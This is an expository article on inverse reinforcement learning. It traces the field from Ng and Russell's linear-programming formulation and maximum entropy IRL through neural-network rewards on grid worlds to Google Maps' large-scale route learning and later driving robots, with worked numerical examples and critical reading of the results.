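# Inverse reinforcement learning with neural-network rewards, and how learned rewards are used to outperform demonstrations

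## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which goal would explain the recorded behaviour of a person or program. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which scores states of the world, or actions in them, by how good they are. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the name also covers the methods for solving this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, somebody supplies the reward, and the learner improves its behaviour by trial and error to earn more of it.

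Early methods computed the reward from a short list of hand-picked quantities. From about 2015, researchers began replacing the list with neural networks, which can compute a reward from raw sensor readings, images or text. Much of the interest in learning a reward comes from the chance to outperform the demonstrator. Copying someone's behaviour tends to reproduce its faults, whereas an RL algorithm that optimises a sufficiently accurate reward can keep improving past the demonstrator's level.

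### States, actions, rewards and two ways to use a demonstration

When a taxi driver crosses a city, the state is the road segment the taxi is on, and an action is the turn the driver takes at the next junction. The dynamics are the rule by which actions change the state. On a road map, the result of each turn is nearly certain, but in general the dynamics give probabilities for the next state, since a driver who tries to change lanes in heavy traffic may not manage it. The driver's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of turning left at a particular junction. A trajectory is the sequence of road segments and turns in one recorded trip.

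The reward function might subtract one point for every second on a segment and five more for a hard left across traffic. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The return of a trip is the sum of the rewards along it. Often the sum discounts the future, so that a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The formal definition in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires either a discount factor below 1 or a limit on the number of steps, to keep the sum finite. States, actions, dynamics, discount and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for RL. A learner in this setting drives, collects rewards, and becomes more likely to make the turns that led to high returns.

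All of this requires someone to write down the reward, which is harder than it looks for driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of what a driver trades off: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither thought he could say how much weight each factor should get. They reported that in practice engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. An optimiser may also exploit a badly written reward in ways nobody wanted. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives this danger as one reason to learn from demonstrations instead.

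There are two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. For the taxi, this means fitting a model to pairs of junction and turn, with no reward, map or trial driving. IRL uses the same trips to find a reward function that would explain the driver's choices, then uses an RL algorithm to learn a policy from that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as the difference between "how" the demonstrator acts and "why".

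### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the general problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its body. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this problem for Markov decision processes, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. The intended uses were teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

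Their central result characterises every reward that fits. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state carries the name $a_1$. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ for the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state. The value $V$ of a state is the discounted return the demonstrator can expect from there on, so it equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

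$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad \text{hence} \quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. For every other action $a$, then,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour, because no turn the driver takes is better or worse than another. The same is true of a reward of 7 in every state, because the probabilities in each row of $P_{a_1}$ and of $P_a$ add up to one and the difference cancels. Any reward that fits will also fit when doubled. Subtler changes, known as reward shaping, alter the rewards of individual steps but leave the best policy the same.

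Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and addressed it by adding two preferences. Among the rewards that satisfy the condition, they looked for one that makes the demonstrator's action better than the next best action by as much as possible, and they capped the size of the rewards so that this gap could not grow without limit. They also penalised the sum of the absolute rewards, which keeps the function simple by pushing the reward in most states to exactly zero. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The preferences are sensible, but they come from the designers rather than the data, and a heavy enough penalty makes the all-zero reward the solution again.

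More recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress. They also found conditions that remove this ambiguity for a demonstrator whose choices include a specific kind of randomness. The demonstrator must be observed pursuing the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough from each other, and most datasets include neither kind of variation.

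### Linear rewards and matched averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get a good policy without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s),$$

where each feature $\phi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a person has chosen in advance, for instance whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The expected return of a policy is then the same weighted sum applied to its feature averages $\mu$, meaning the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on an average run. Suppose a learner's averages lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's averages $\mu_E$. For any weights of length at most one,

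$$|w\cdot\mu - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \mu-\mu_E\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The learner therefore earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator on the true reward, whatever the true weights are. A policy that matches the averages exactly earns exactly the demonstrator's return, so it cannot do better.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and measures its feature averages. In each round, it finds the weights on which the demonstrator beats every earlier policy by the widest margin, runs RL on the reward they define to get a new policy, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$. A mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run, then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than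 the number of features.

The algorithm was first tested on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks, a few of which carried a reward. A move failed 30% of the time and sent the learner in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a handful of recorded trajectories. A program that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more trajectories. This is early but not very strong evidence for learning a reward, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features supplied to the algorithm, and the copying program did not generalise from one cell to its neighbours.

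In the second test, one of the two authors drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the algorithm returned a weight of −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right lane. In the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as he could, and the weight on collisions was +0.234. The learned policies visibly drove in the demonstrated style every time. Abbeel and Ng did not promise that the algorithm would recover the true weights, and in the fifth style, which was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, it put a small positive weight, 0.009, on collisions even though the driver was not trying to hit anyone.

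Fifteen features described the highway, five for the car's lane (including the two verges) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane. None described cars in neighbouring lanes, so the learned reward could not represent a demonstrator's preference for leaving room for someone about to pull out. A weighted sum also has trouble with combinations of features. If a short gap matters more in one lane than in another, someone must anticipate this and add a feature for it. When the features miss part of the true reward, performance degrades in proportion to the largest error, so the method does not fail completely, but it still depends heavily on how well someone chose the features. A separate feature for every state and action can represent any reward, but it prevents generalisation, since a weight learned for one street has no bearing on the next.

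Abbeel and Ng named non-linear rewards and automatic feature construction as open problems. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) made an early attempt to construct features automatically. They compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's on their own highway task, using a stretch of road that was not in the training data.

### The maximum entropy model

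Matching feature averages leaves a second ambiguity, in the behaviour, because many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same averages. Real demonstrators are also inconsistent. A driver who takes the best route on most days and a poor one on others is not optimal for any interesting reward. According to Jordan Alexander's explainer *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), Ng and Russell had singled out suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

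Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered both points with one assumption. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature averages, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form. For a trajectory $\tau$ with return $R_\theta(\tau)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward,

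$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}.$$

Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Dividing by the partition function $Z$, the sum of the exponentiated returns of all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities sum to one. This model gives poor choices a low probability, whereas Ng and Russell's condition would have ruled them out.

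Fitting the reward means choosing $\theta$ to make the $m$ recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Their average log-probability is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_\theta(\tau_i) - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating the first term is immediate. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\tau} e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\,\nabla R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla R_\theta(\tau),$$

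which is an average over the trajectories the model expects. Put together,

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla R_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla R_\theta(\tau).$$

The gradient is the average of $\nabla R_\theta(\tau)$ over the demonstrations minus its average under the model. Following it raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the model predicts, and lowers the reward for whatever the demonstrator does less often. With a linear reward, $\nabla R_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature totals, so the gradient is zero when the feature averages match, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition. The derivation works for any differentiable reward, including a neural network, but the guarantee of a single best fit that Ziebart and colleagues had for linear rewards and deterministic dynamics then no longer applies.

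Suppose a taxi driver chooses among three routes across the city, taking them on 80%, 15% and 5% of trips, and the current reward gives them returns of 1, 0 and −1. If each route's return is a separate parameter, the gradient for a route is the fraction of trips the driver took on it minus the model's probability for it.

| Route | Return | exp(return) | Model's probability | Driver's share | Gradient |
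|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 | 0.80 | +0.135 |
| B | 0 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.15 | −0.095 |
| C | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 0.05 | −0.040 |

The exponentials add up to 4.086, which is $Z$. The driver chooses route A more often than the model predicts, so route A's return should rise and the other two should fall. Adding the gradient once changes the returns to 1.135, −0.095 and −1.040, and the model's probabilities to 0.711, 0.208 and 0.081. Repeating this step eventually matches the probabilities to the driver's choices. A's return is then 1.67 above B's (the logarithm of 80/15), and B's is 1.10 above C's (the logarithm of 15/5).

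The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it would predict a third of the trips on each route, and the gradient would immediately change it. The data still don't determine a unique reward. Adding 10 to all three returns changes no probability, and the data constrain only each route's total return, not how that return is divided among its streets.

In this example, with B's return fixed at 0, the fitted returns for A, B and C are 1.67, 0 and −1.10. The driver, who takes B or C on one trip in five, averages 1.28, while a policy that always takes A gets 1.67. A learner can therefore beat its demonstrator on the fitted reward by always taking A. But this advantage depends on treating the trips on B and C as mistakes. If the driver took B on some mornings because A was jammed, and the reward function has no access to the traffic, then optimising the reward discards what the driver knew about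 the traffic.

With three routes, one can write $Z$ out by hand. In a real city, the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards over the map. For each segment, they computed the sum of exponentiated returns over every way of continuing from it, using the sums for its neighbours. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each segment, which is all that is needed to compute the gradient. This method requires knowing the map. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on the demonstrator's behaviour.

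They tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Each path came with 22 hand-made counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model predicted the route from the start and destination. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, against 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. An earlier IRL model that assigns probabilities turn by turn came closest, reaching 77.7% in its better variant.

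That margin is small, and the better argument for the maximum entropy model is the principle that equally good routes should get equal probability. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination and two of them begin on the same street. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The turn-by-turn model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25% simply because of where the roads fork. Both models depended on the same 22 counts, none of which included the time of day, although the cabs drove at all hours.

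### Three claims to test

Cloning the driver's turns would be simpler than recovering a reward. Abbeel and Ng justified the extra work with what they called a presupposition of the whole field of RL, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That is an assumption, but the case for recovering a reward rests on three claims that experiments can test. The first is that a reward transfers to new settings. If a bridge closes, a list of habitual turns is useless at the river, while a reward for quick and easy streets still ranks the detours. This works only if the fitting procedure picked, from the many rewards that explain the old trips, one that also holds on the new map. The second claim is that a reward teaches recovery from errors. A cloned policy that makes a small error can drift into states the demonstrator never visited and make larger errors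 there. A reward could guide it back, provided that its scores are meaningful in those states. The third and most ambitious claim is that RL can optimise a learned reward to outperform the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally meant to outperform its source, and that a policy trained on a recovered reward may equal or exceed it. A policy could make a modest improvement by avoiding the demonstrator's occasional lapses. Finding a better route than any the driver ever took requires a reward that is accurate for behaviour nobody demonstrated. Demonstrations alone may not contain that information, which is why some later methods also use a ranking of the demonstrations from worse to better.

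## Neural rewards on a known map, from grid worlds to Google Maps

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) keeps the maximum entropy model of the demonstrator but replaces the reward's weighted sum of features with a neural network, so nobody has to guess which combinations of features matter. This works because the maximum entropy gradient applies to any differentiable reward. The method needs a known map and has to plan over all of it at every training step. That took little computation on the small grids used in 2015, but it was the main difficulty eight years later, when a team at Google trained the same kind of reward on the world's roads.

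### Nonlinear rewards before neural networks

Researchers could already learn some nonlinear rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun's 2010 feature construction method and Choi and Kim's 2013 Bayesian successor built logical combinations of the supplied features, such as "within three cells of a red object and within two cells of a blue one", and learned a reward from them. This representation is compact when a few combinations explain the behaviour, but when the reward depends jointly on many yes-or-no features, the number of combinations can double with each added feature.

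In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, tried a more flexible model. A Gaussian process estimates the reward of a state from its similarity to a set of reference states, where the similarity of two feature lists $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x') = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j (x_j - x'_j)^2\Big).$$

The learned number $\lambda_j$ measures the relevance of feature $j$, and a feature whose $\lambda_j$ falls to zero has no effect on the reward. If $u$ is the list of rewards at the reference states, $K$ is the table of those states' similarities to one another, and $k_x$ is the list of their similarities to a state $x$, then the reward of $x$ is $r(x) = k_x^{\top} K^{-1} u$. Fitting adjusts $u$, $\beta$ and the $\lambda_j$ to make the demonstrations probable under the maximum entropy model while favouring simple rewards.

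This needs very little data. On a 32 by 32 grid with 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the learned rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. But the algorithm has to invert the matrix $K$ at every step of the fit, and the work grows with the cube of the number of reference states, so doubling them means about eight times as much computation. Levine and colleagues used every state that the demonstrator had visited, plus some random ones, so the computation grows with the amount of data. A simple reward needs fewer reference states (two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions), but an intricate one needs many. A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so the time it takes to score a state doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

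### One training step

Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm repeats four operations. First, the network takes the features of every cell as input and outputs a reward map, with one reward per cell.

Second, soft value iteration turns the map into a policy. It starts with a value of 0 at the goal and minus infinity everywhere else, and repeatedly applies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

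where $T$ gives the dynamics, until the values stop changing. $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary value iteration would set $V(s)$ to the largest $Q$. The soft version comes out a little higher when a state has several good options. The policy is $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, which is nearly deterministic where one action is much better than the rest and close to random where they are about equal. On a deterministic map, this is Ziebart and colleagues' backward pass written in logarithms, and the value of the starting cell is $\log Z$. Transport economists use the same recursion under the name recursive logit. As Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain, they derive it by assuming that a traveller's preference for each option includes an independent random term of a particular form.

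Third, the algorithm assigns probability 1 to the starting cell and uses the policy and the dynamics to compute how that probability spreads at each step, removing any that reaches the goal. Summing each cell's probability over all steps gives the expected visit counts $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$.

Fourth, it subtracts these from the demonstrator's average visit counts $\mu_D$ and uses the difference as the error signal for ordinary backpropagation:

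$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s).$$

Nobody has labelled any cell as good or bad, so the demonstrator's visits take the place of the labels that supervised learning would use to compute the error.

A grid of six cells is enough to illustrate one update. The top row is A, B, C and the bottom row is D, E and the goal G. Every trip starts at A and moves only right or down, so the possible routes are A-B-C-G, A-B-E-G and A-D-E-G. Cells C and E slope, and cells D and E are wet. The demonstrator makes ten trips, eight by the first route and one by each of the others. The network has a single hidden unit, $h = \max(0, \text{slope} + \text{wet} - 1)$, which equals 1 only where the ground is both sloping and wet. The network outputs the reward $r = -1 + wh$. The weight $w$ starts at 0, so leaving any cell initially gives a reward of $-1$.

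| Cell | Reward | Soft value | Expected visits | Demonstrated visits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1.90 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1.31 | 0.667 | 0.9 | +0.233 |
| C | −1 | −1.00 | 0.333 | 0.8 | +0.467 |
| D | −1 | −2.00 | 0.333 | 0.1 | −0.233 |
| E | −1 | −1.00 | 0.667 | 0.2 | −0.467 |

B is worth more than D because it leaves two ways to reach the goal. At A, the policy goes right with probability 2/3, and at B it chooses evenly, so each route has probability 1/3. The errors at B and D are side effects of the demonstrator's dislike of E, since B lies on the way to C and D leads only to E. They don't affect the gradient for $w$, because the hidden unit is 0 in both cells. That gradient comes only from E and is −0.467. After a step of size 1, E's reward is −1.467 and the first route's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.444. The weights inside the hidden unit don't change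 in this update, because backpropagation multiplies their error by $w$, which was 0, but they would change from the next update on. If only $w$ is adjusted, it converges to −2.08 and the model reproduces the 80%, 10% and 10% exactly.

A weighted sum of slope and wetness can't do this. Every route crosses exactly one sloping cell, so the slope weight has no effect, and the best wetness weight gives the routes 75%, 20% and 5%. That weight penalises D for being wet, although the demonstrator minded wet ground only on a slope.

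### Grid-world results

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on Objectworld, a benchmark that Levine and colleagues had introduced with their Gaussian-process method. Objectworld is a 32 by 32 grid containing coloured objects, and the features are distances to the nearest object of each colour. The reward is positive within three cells of the first colour and within two of the second, negative within three cells of the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The other colours don't affect the reward. The demonstrations came from the optimal policy with 30% of the actions replaced by random ones. The score was the expected value difference, which is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

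The linear maximum entropy method inevitably did badly. The Gaussian process did well after a few demonstrations, and the network caught up as the number of demonstrations grew. The network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process when there were many distracting colours. Its only advantage over the Gaussian process on this benchmark was that its computation scaled better.

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed a second benchmark, Binaryworld, that is much harder for the older methods. Each cell is red or blue at random, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and otherwise zero. A linear reward can't rise at four blue cells and then fall at five. A Gaussian process treats blocks with four and five blue cells as almost identical, so it smooths over the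 difference between their rewards. Choi and Kim's logical combinations could represent the rule only by listing all $2^9 = 512$ colourings. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations and clearly beat all three rivals. Wulfmeier and colleagues chose the test to suit their network, so the result is better evidence about the rivals' weaknesses than about how common such rewards are.

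Both benchmarks included new random grids, on which a planner used the learned reward without retraining. The network did well there too, which supports a mild form of the claim that rewards transfer, since the new grids had the same features, dynamics and rule. The learned policy was also close to the true optimum, and therefore better than the demonstrator, who picked 30% of its moves at random. This was possible because the demonstrator's mistakes were random and averaged out over many trips. If the demonstrator had made the same mistake every time, the learned reward would have included it as a preference.

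In a final experiment, the network was given only which object, if any, stood on each cell, without distances or neighbourhood colours. The first two of its five layers were convolutional, computing each cell's output from the 3 by 3 block around it. With more demonstrations, its performance approached that of the network with hand-made features. It couldn't have done better, because the true reward was defined in terms of those features, an advantage that hand-made features wouldn't have on a real robot.

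*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied the method to real driving data. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart more than 120 km along pavements and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England, and the recordings yielded over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. Laser scanners supplied the map, a 25-metre square of 10,000 cells, each with a mean height, a height variance and a flag for whether any scan had covered it. The learned cost map did significantly better than the hand-designed one then in use on the group's vehicles. It also kept working when the sensors were miscalibrated, while the hand-designed map failed catastrophically. Wulfmeier and colleagues had argued that demonstrations can correct such errors. For example, if drivers regularly pass between two bollards, the network can learn that the gap is passable even though the distorted scan makes it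 look too narrow.

### Planning over the world's roads

Planning thousands of times over a grid of 10,000 cells is easy. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the same idea to a road network with 200 million states. States are road segments and actions are turns, as in the taxi example. The demonstrations were anonymized trips by people using the app's navigation, collected over two weeks. About 110 million were used for training and 10 million for validation. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 segments.

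Learning a reward has a practical advantage over cloning here. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table-based policy needs separate entries for every destination, while one reward per turn works for all of them. Google can compute the rewards for every road in advance, store them, and answer each request with a fast graph search, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every junction of every requested route.

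Training is the hard part because each step requires soft value iteration and a forward pass for each trip's destination. Barnes and colleagues reduced this computation in four ways.

**Graph compression.** Computer chips built for matrix arithmetic work best with a table in which every segment has the same number of exits, so segments with few exits need padding, which wastes space. To reduce the padding, the team split the rare segments with many exits into several with fewer, which leaves the routes unchanged. They also merged each segment that has only one exit into the next one and added up their features. Merging is exact for a linear reward and approximate for a neural one. Together, the two changes made training 2.7 times as fast without reducing accuracy.

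The team parallelised training spatially by dividing the world into regions, each with its own reward model trained on that region's trips. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's endpoints.

Soft value iteration normally starts from minus infinity everywhere but the destination, and information spreads outwards by one segment per round. Barnes and colleagues instead started from the return of the single best route from each segment, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds quickly. In the six-cell grid, this would mean starting A at −3, not far from its final value of −1.90. The best route's exponentiated return is one term of the sum over all routes, so the starting value never exceeds the final value and is closer to it than minus infinity. They called this change MaxEnt++, and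 it made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

Maximum entropy IRL gives some probability to every possible route, including detours far from where the traveller went. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP) spreads probability over alternatives only for the next $H$ turns, then follows the single best route to the destination. It computes this policy by taking the best-route values from Dijkstra's algorithm and applying $H$ rounds of soft value iteration to them. At each point of a recorded trip, the gradient compares what follows from the traveller's actual turn with what the policy would have done from the same place.

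Several older algorithms are special cases of this method with particular values of $H$. With $H = 0$ it is maximum margin planning, which compares the traveller's route with only one alternative, the best route under the current reward (adjusted by a safety margin). With $H = 1$ it is Bayesian IRL, where only the next turn is random, and with $H$ infinite it is the maximum entropy method. $H = 10$ produced the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people also plan this way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest. This is a guess, since their experiment measured only how well the model fitted.

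### What the 16–24% gain measures

The abstract reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality at a global scale". *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a blog post on the same project, describes the figure as a relative improvement in the route match rate, which is the percentage of travelled routes that the system's suggestion matches exactly. This metric measures agreement with the routes people took, so a suggestion that differs by one segment counts as a failure even if it is quicker.

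For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned baseline (predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads) to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The average overlap between suggested and travelled routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1%. The 24% figure is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers in nine test areas, including Cairo, Kolkata, Manila and Nottingham. The abstract and the blog post both present it as global, but the team had no worldwide two-wheeler data.

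The results from those nine areas also show where the gain came from. All the learned rewards below were trained with RHIP.

| Reward | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One adjustable number per road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
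| Network plus one number per segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The neural network improves on the linear reward by less than a percentage point. Most of the overall improvement comes from what is essentially a large lookup table, which has 360 million parameters worldwide, compared with 144,000 for the networks. The algorithm also matters. With the same best reward model, a neural version of maximum margin planning reached only 46.8% for driving and 52.2% for two-wheelers, more than three points behind RHIP. The methods that give probabilities to alternative turns or routes performed almost equally well. RHIP beat the next best of them by 0.23 points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers, but neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.051 and 0.122).

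The table of segments is useful because it corrects errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate, so the system sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate is almost never closed and people drive through it, so training put a large positive correction on that segment. In Spokane, in the United States, training put a large negative correction on a stretch that the data wrongly listed as drivable. These corrections improve routes for users, but they compensate for map errors rather than reflect drivers' preferences. If someone started locking the Nottingham gate, the system would keep sending drivers there until the next training run updated the stored reward.

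This weakens the study as evidence for transfer. The rewards carry over to new destinations, which is what a routing service needs, but a number attached to one road can't carry over to another. The validation trips also came from the same roads and the same two weeks as the training trips. When the team tested each region's model in other regions, performance dropped. They took this as a sign of local preferences, and it was one reason they didn't train on a small area and deploy the result everywhere.

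The match rate cannot show whether the suggested routes are better than the demonstrated ones, because a perfect score would mean reproducing every traveller's route, including wrong turns. A suggested route may well be better than many of the trips the reward was learned from, since the search returns the best route under a reward averaged over many people. Testing that would require travel times, or drivers' own choices between routes. Barnes mentions live experiments with "intuitive wins" for users but gives no numbers. The trips also came from people who were following navigation, so their routes partly reflect what Google Maps had already suggested.

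### What did not work at this scale

The maximum entropy method was unstable on the road network because its partition function sums over all routes, including those that circle a block any number of times. Suppose a driver can return to a junction by either of two loops, each with a reward of −0.5. Every extra lap doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per lap and the sum is infinite. With a reward of −1 per loop, the factor is 0.74 and the sum converges. Barnes and colleagues saw the training loss jump when rewards came close to zero, and proved that it becomes infinite once the largest eigenvalue of the road graph without its destination, which corresponds to this factor, exceeds 1. Careful initialisation and small enough learning steps kept the problem manageable, and RHIP with a finite horizon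 doesn't have it.

The team also tried to replace soft value iteration with a faster solver. In exponentiated form, the iteration repeatedly multiplies a list of values by the same matrix. This is a well-known way to find the matrix's dominant eigenvector, which Arnoldi iteration usually finds faster. Arnoldi iteration failed here because the values shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. It was accurate for the few large values near the destination but not for the tiny ones far away, some of which came out negative. The policy depends on the ratios between neighbouring values, even tiny ones, so these errors ruined it. Solving directly for the visit counts was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes, but not on larger ones.

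They also rejected the simpler design of using the reward to choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps already proposes, because people often took a route that was not on the list.

### Route choice and driving since then

Tran and colleagues reviewed research on route choice up to August 2026. They count planning on very large networks and context-dependent rewards among the better-established results, but they class the Google study itself as emerging evidence because its evaluation is proprietary and a platform selected the routes. They found much less evidence on how travellers respond to actual interventions, such as tolls and closures, or on transfer between road networks. One of the stronger transfer tests they cite, by Zhao and Liang in 2023, used Shanghai taxi records to predict routes to destinations left out of training, but these were in the same city as the training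 data.

The main worry about a neural reward is that it can fit almost any recorded route. A driver who appears to avoid a toll road may be short of money, badly informed or avoiding a traffic jam, or the GPS record may have a gap. The reward can fit the detour in every case, but in most of them it will predict the wrong response to a change in the toll. Few studies try to distinguish these explanations. According to *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025), research on deep IRL for travel has mostly pursued predictive accuracy and paid little attention to what the rewards reveal about people's decisions.

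The idea that Barnes and colleagues rejected for routes has worked rather well in self-driving cars. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a tree search to simulate many possible action sequences for the next few seconds and keep a set of promising ones. A network trained by maximum entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of human driving then picked the most human-like candidate. The partition function becomes a sum over a short list, and training reduces to classification, with the candidate closest to what the human driver did as the right answer. An earlier system used the same kind of scorer but generated its candidates with a fixed recipe. Most of them braked or accelerated too hard, and the safety driver had to take over several times. With the tree search, Tomov and colleagues drove more than 500 miles in and around Las Vegas and reported the best overall balance of safety, progress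 and comfort among the planners they compared. The system covers only lane following and keeping a distance from the car ahead. Most of the safety comes from the search, while the learned reward mainly contributes comfort.

Researchers still train off-road robots on the difference in visit counts, much as Wulfmeier and colleagues did. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a cost for every cell of a 100-metre square around the vehicle. A planner samples many possible paths with a simple steering model and settles on a good one. Training then compares that path's visits with the human driver's on the same 50-metre stretch, rather than computing expected visits over all routes. This is close to the $H = 0$ end of RHIP's range and avoids soft value iteration, but it still relies on a known model of the vehicle. The same network learns to fill in the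 parts of the map that the sensors can't yet see, using what the robot observed later in the drive. In tests on a real vehicle, filling in the map and being careful where the costs were uncertain together cut navigation errors by 80% and made the vehicle 5% faster. These two changes accounted for most of the gain on the vehicle, although the learned cost was necessary for good paths in the offline comparisons.

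## Guided cost learning on a real robot

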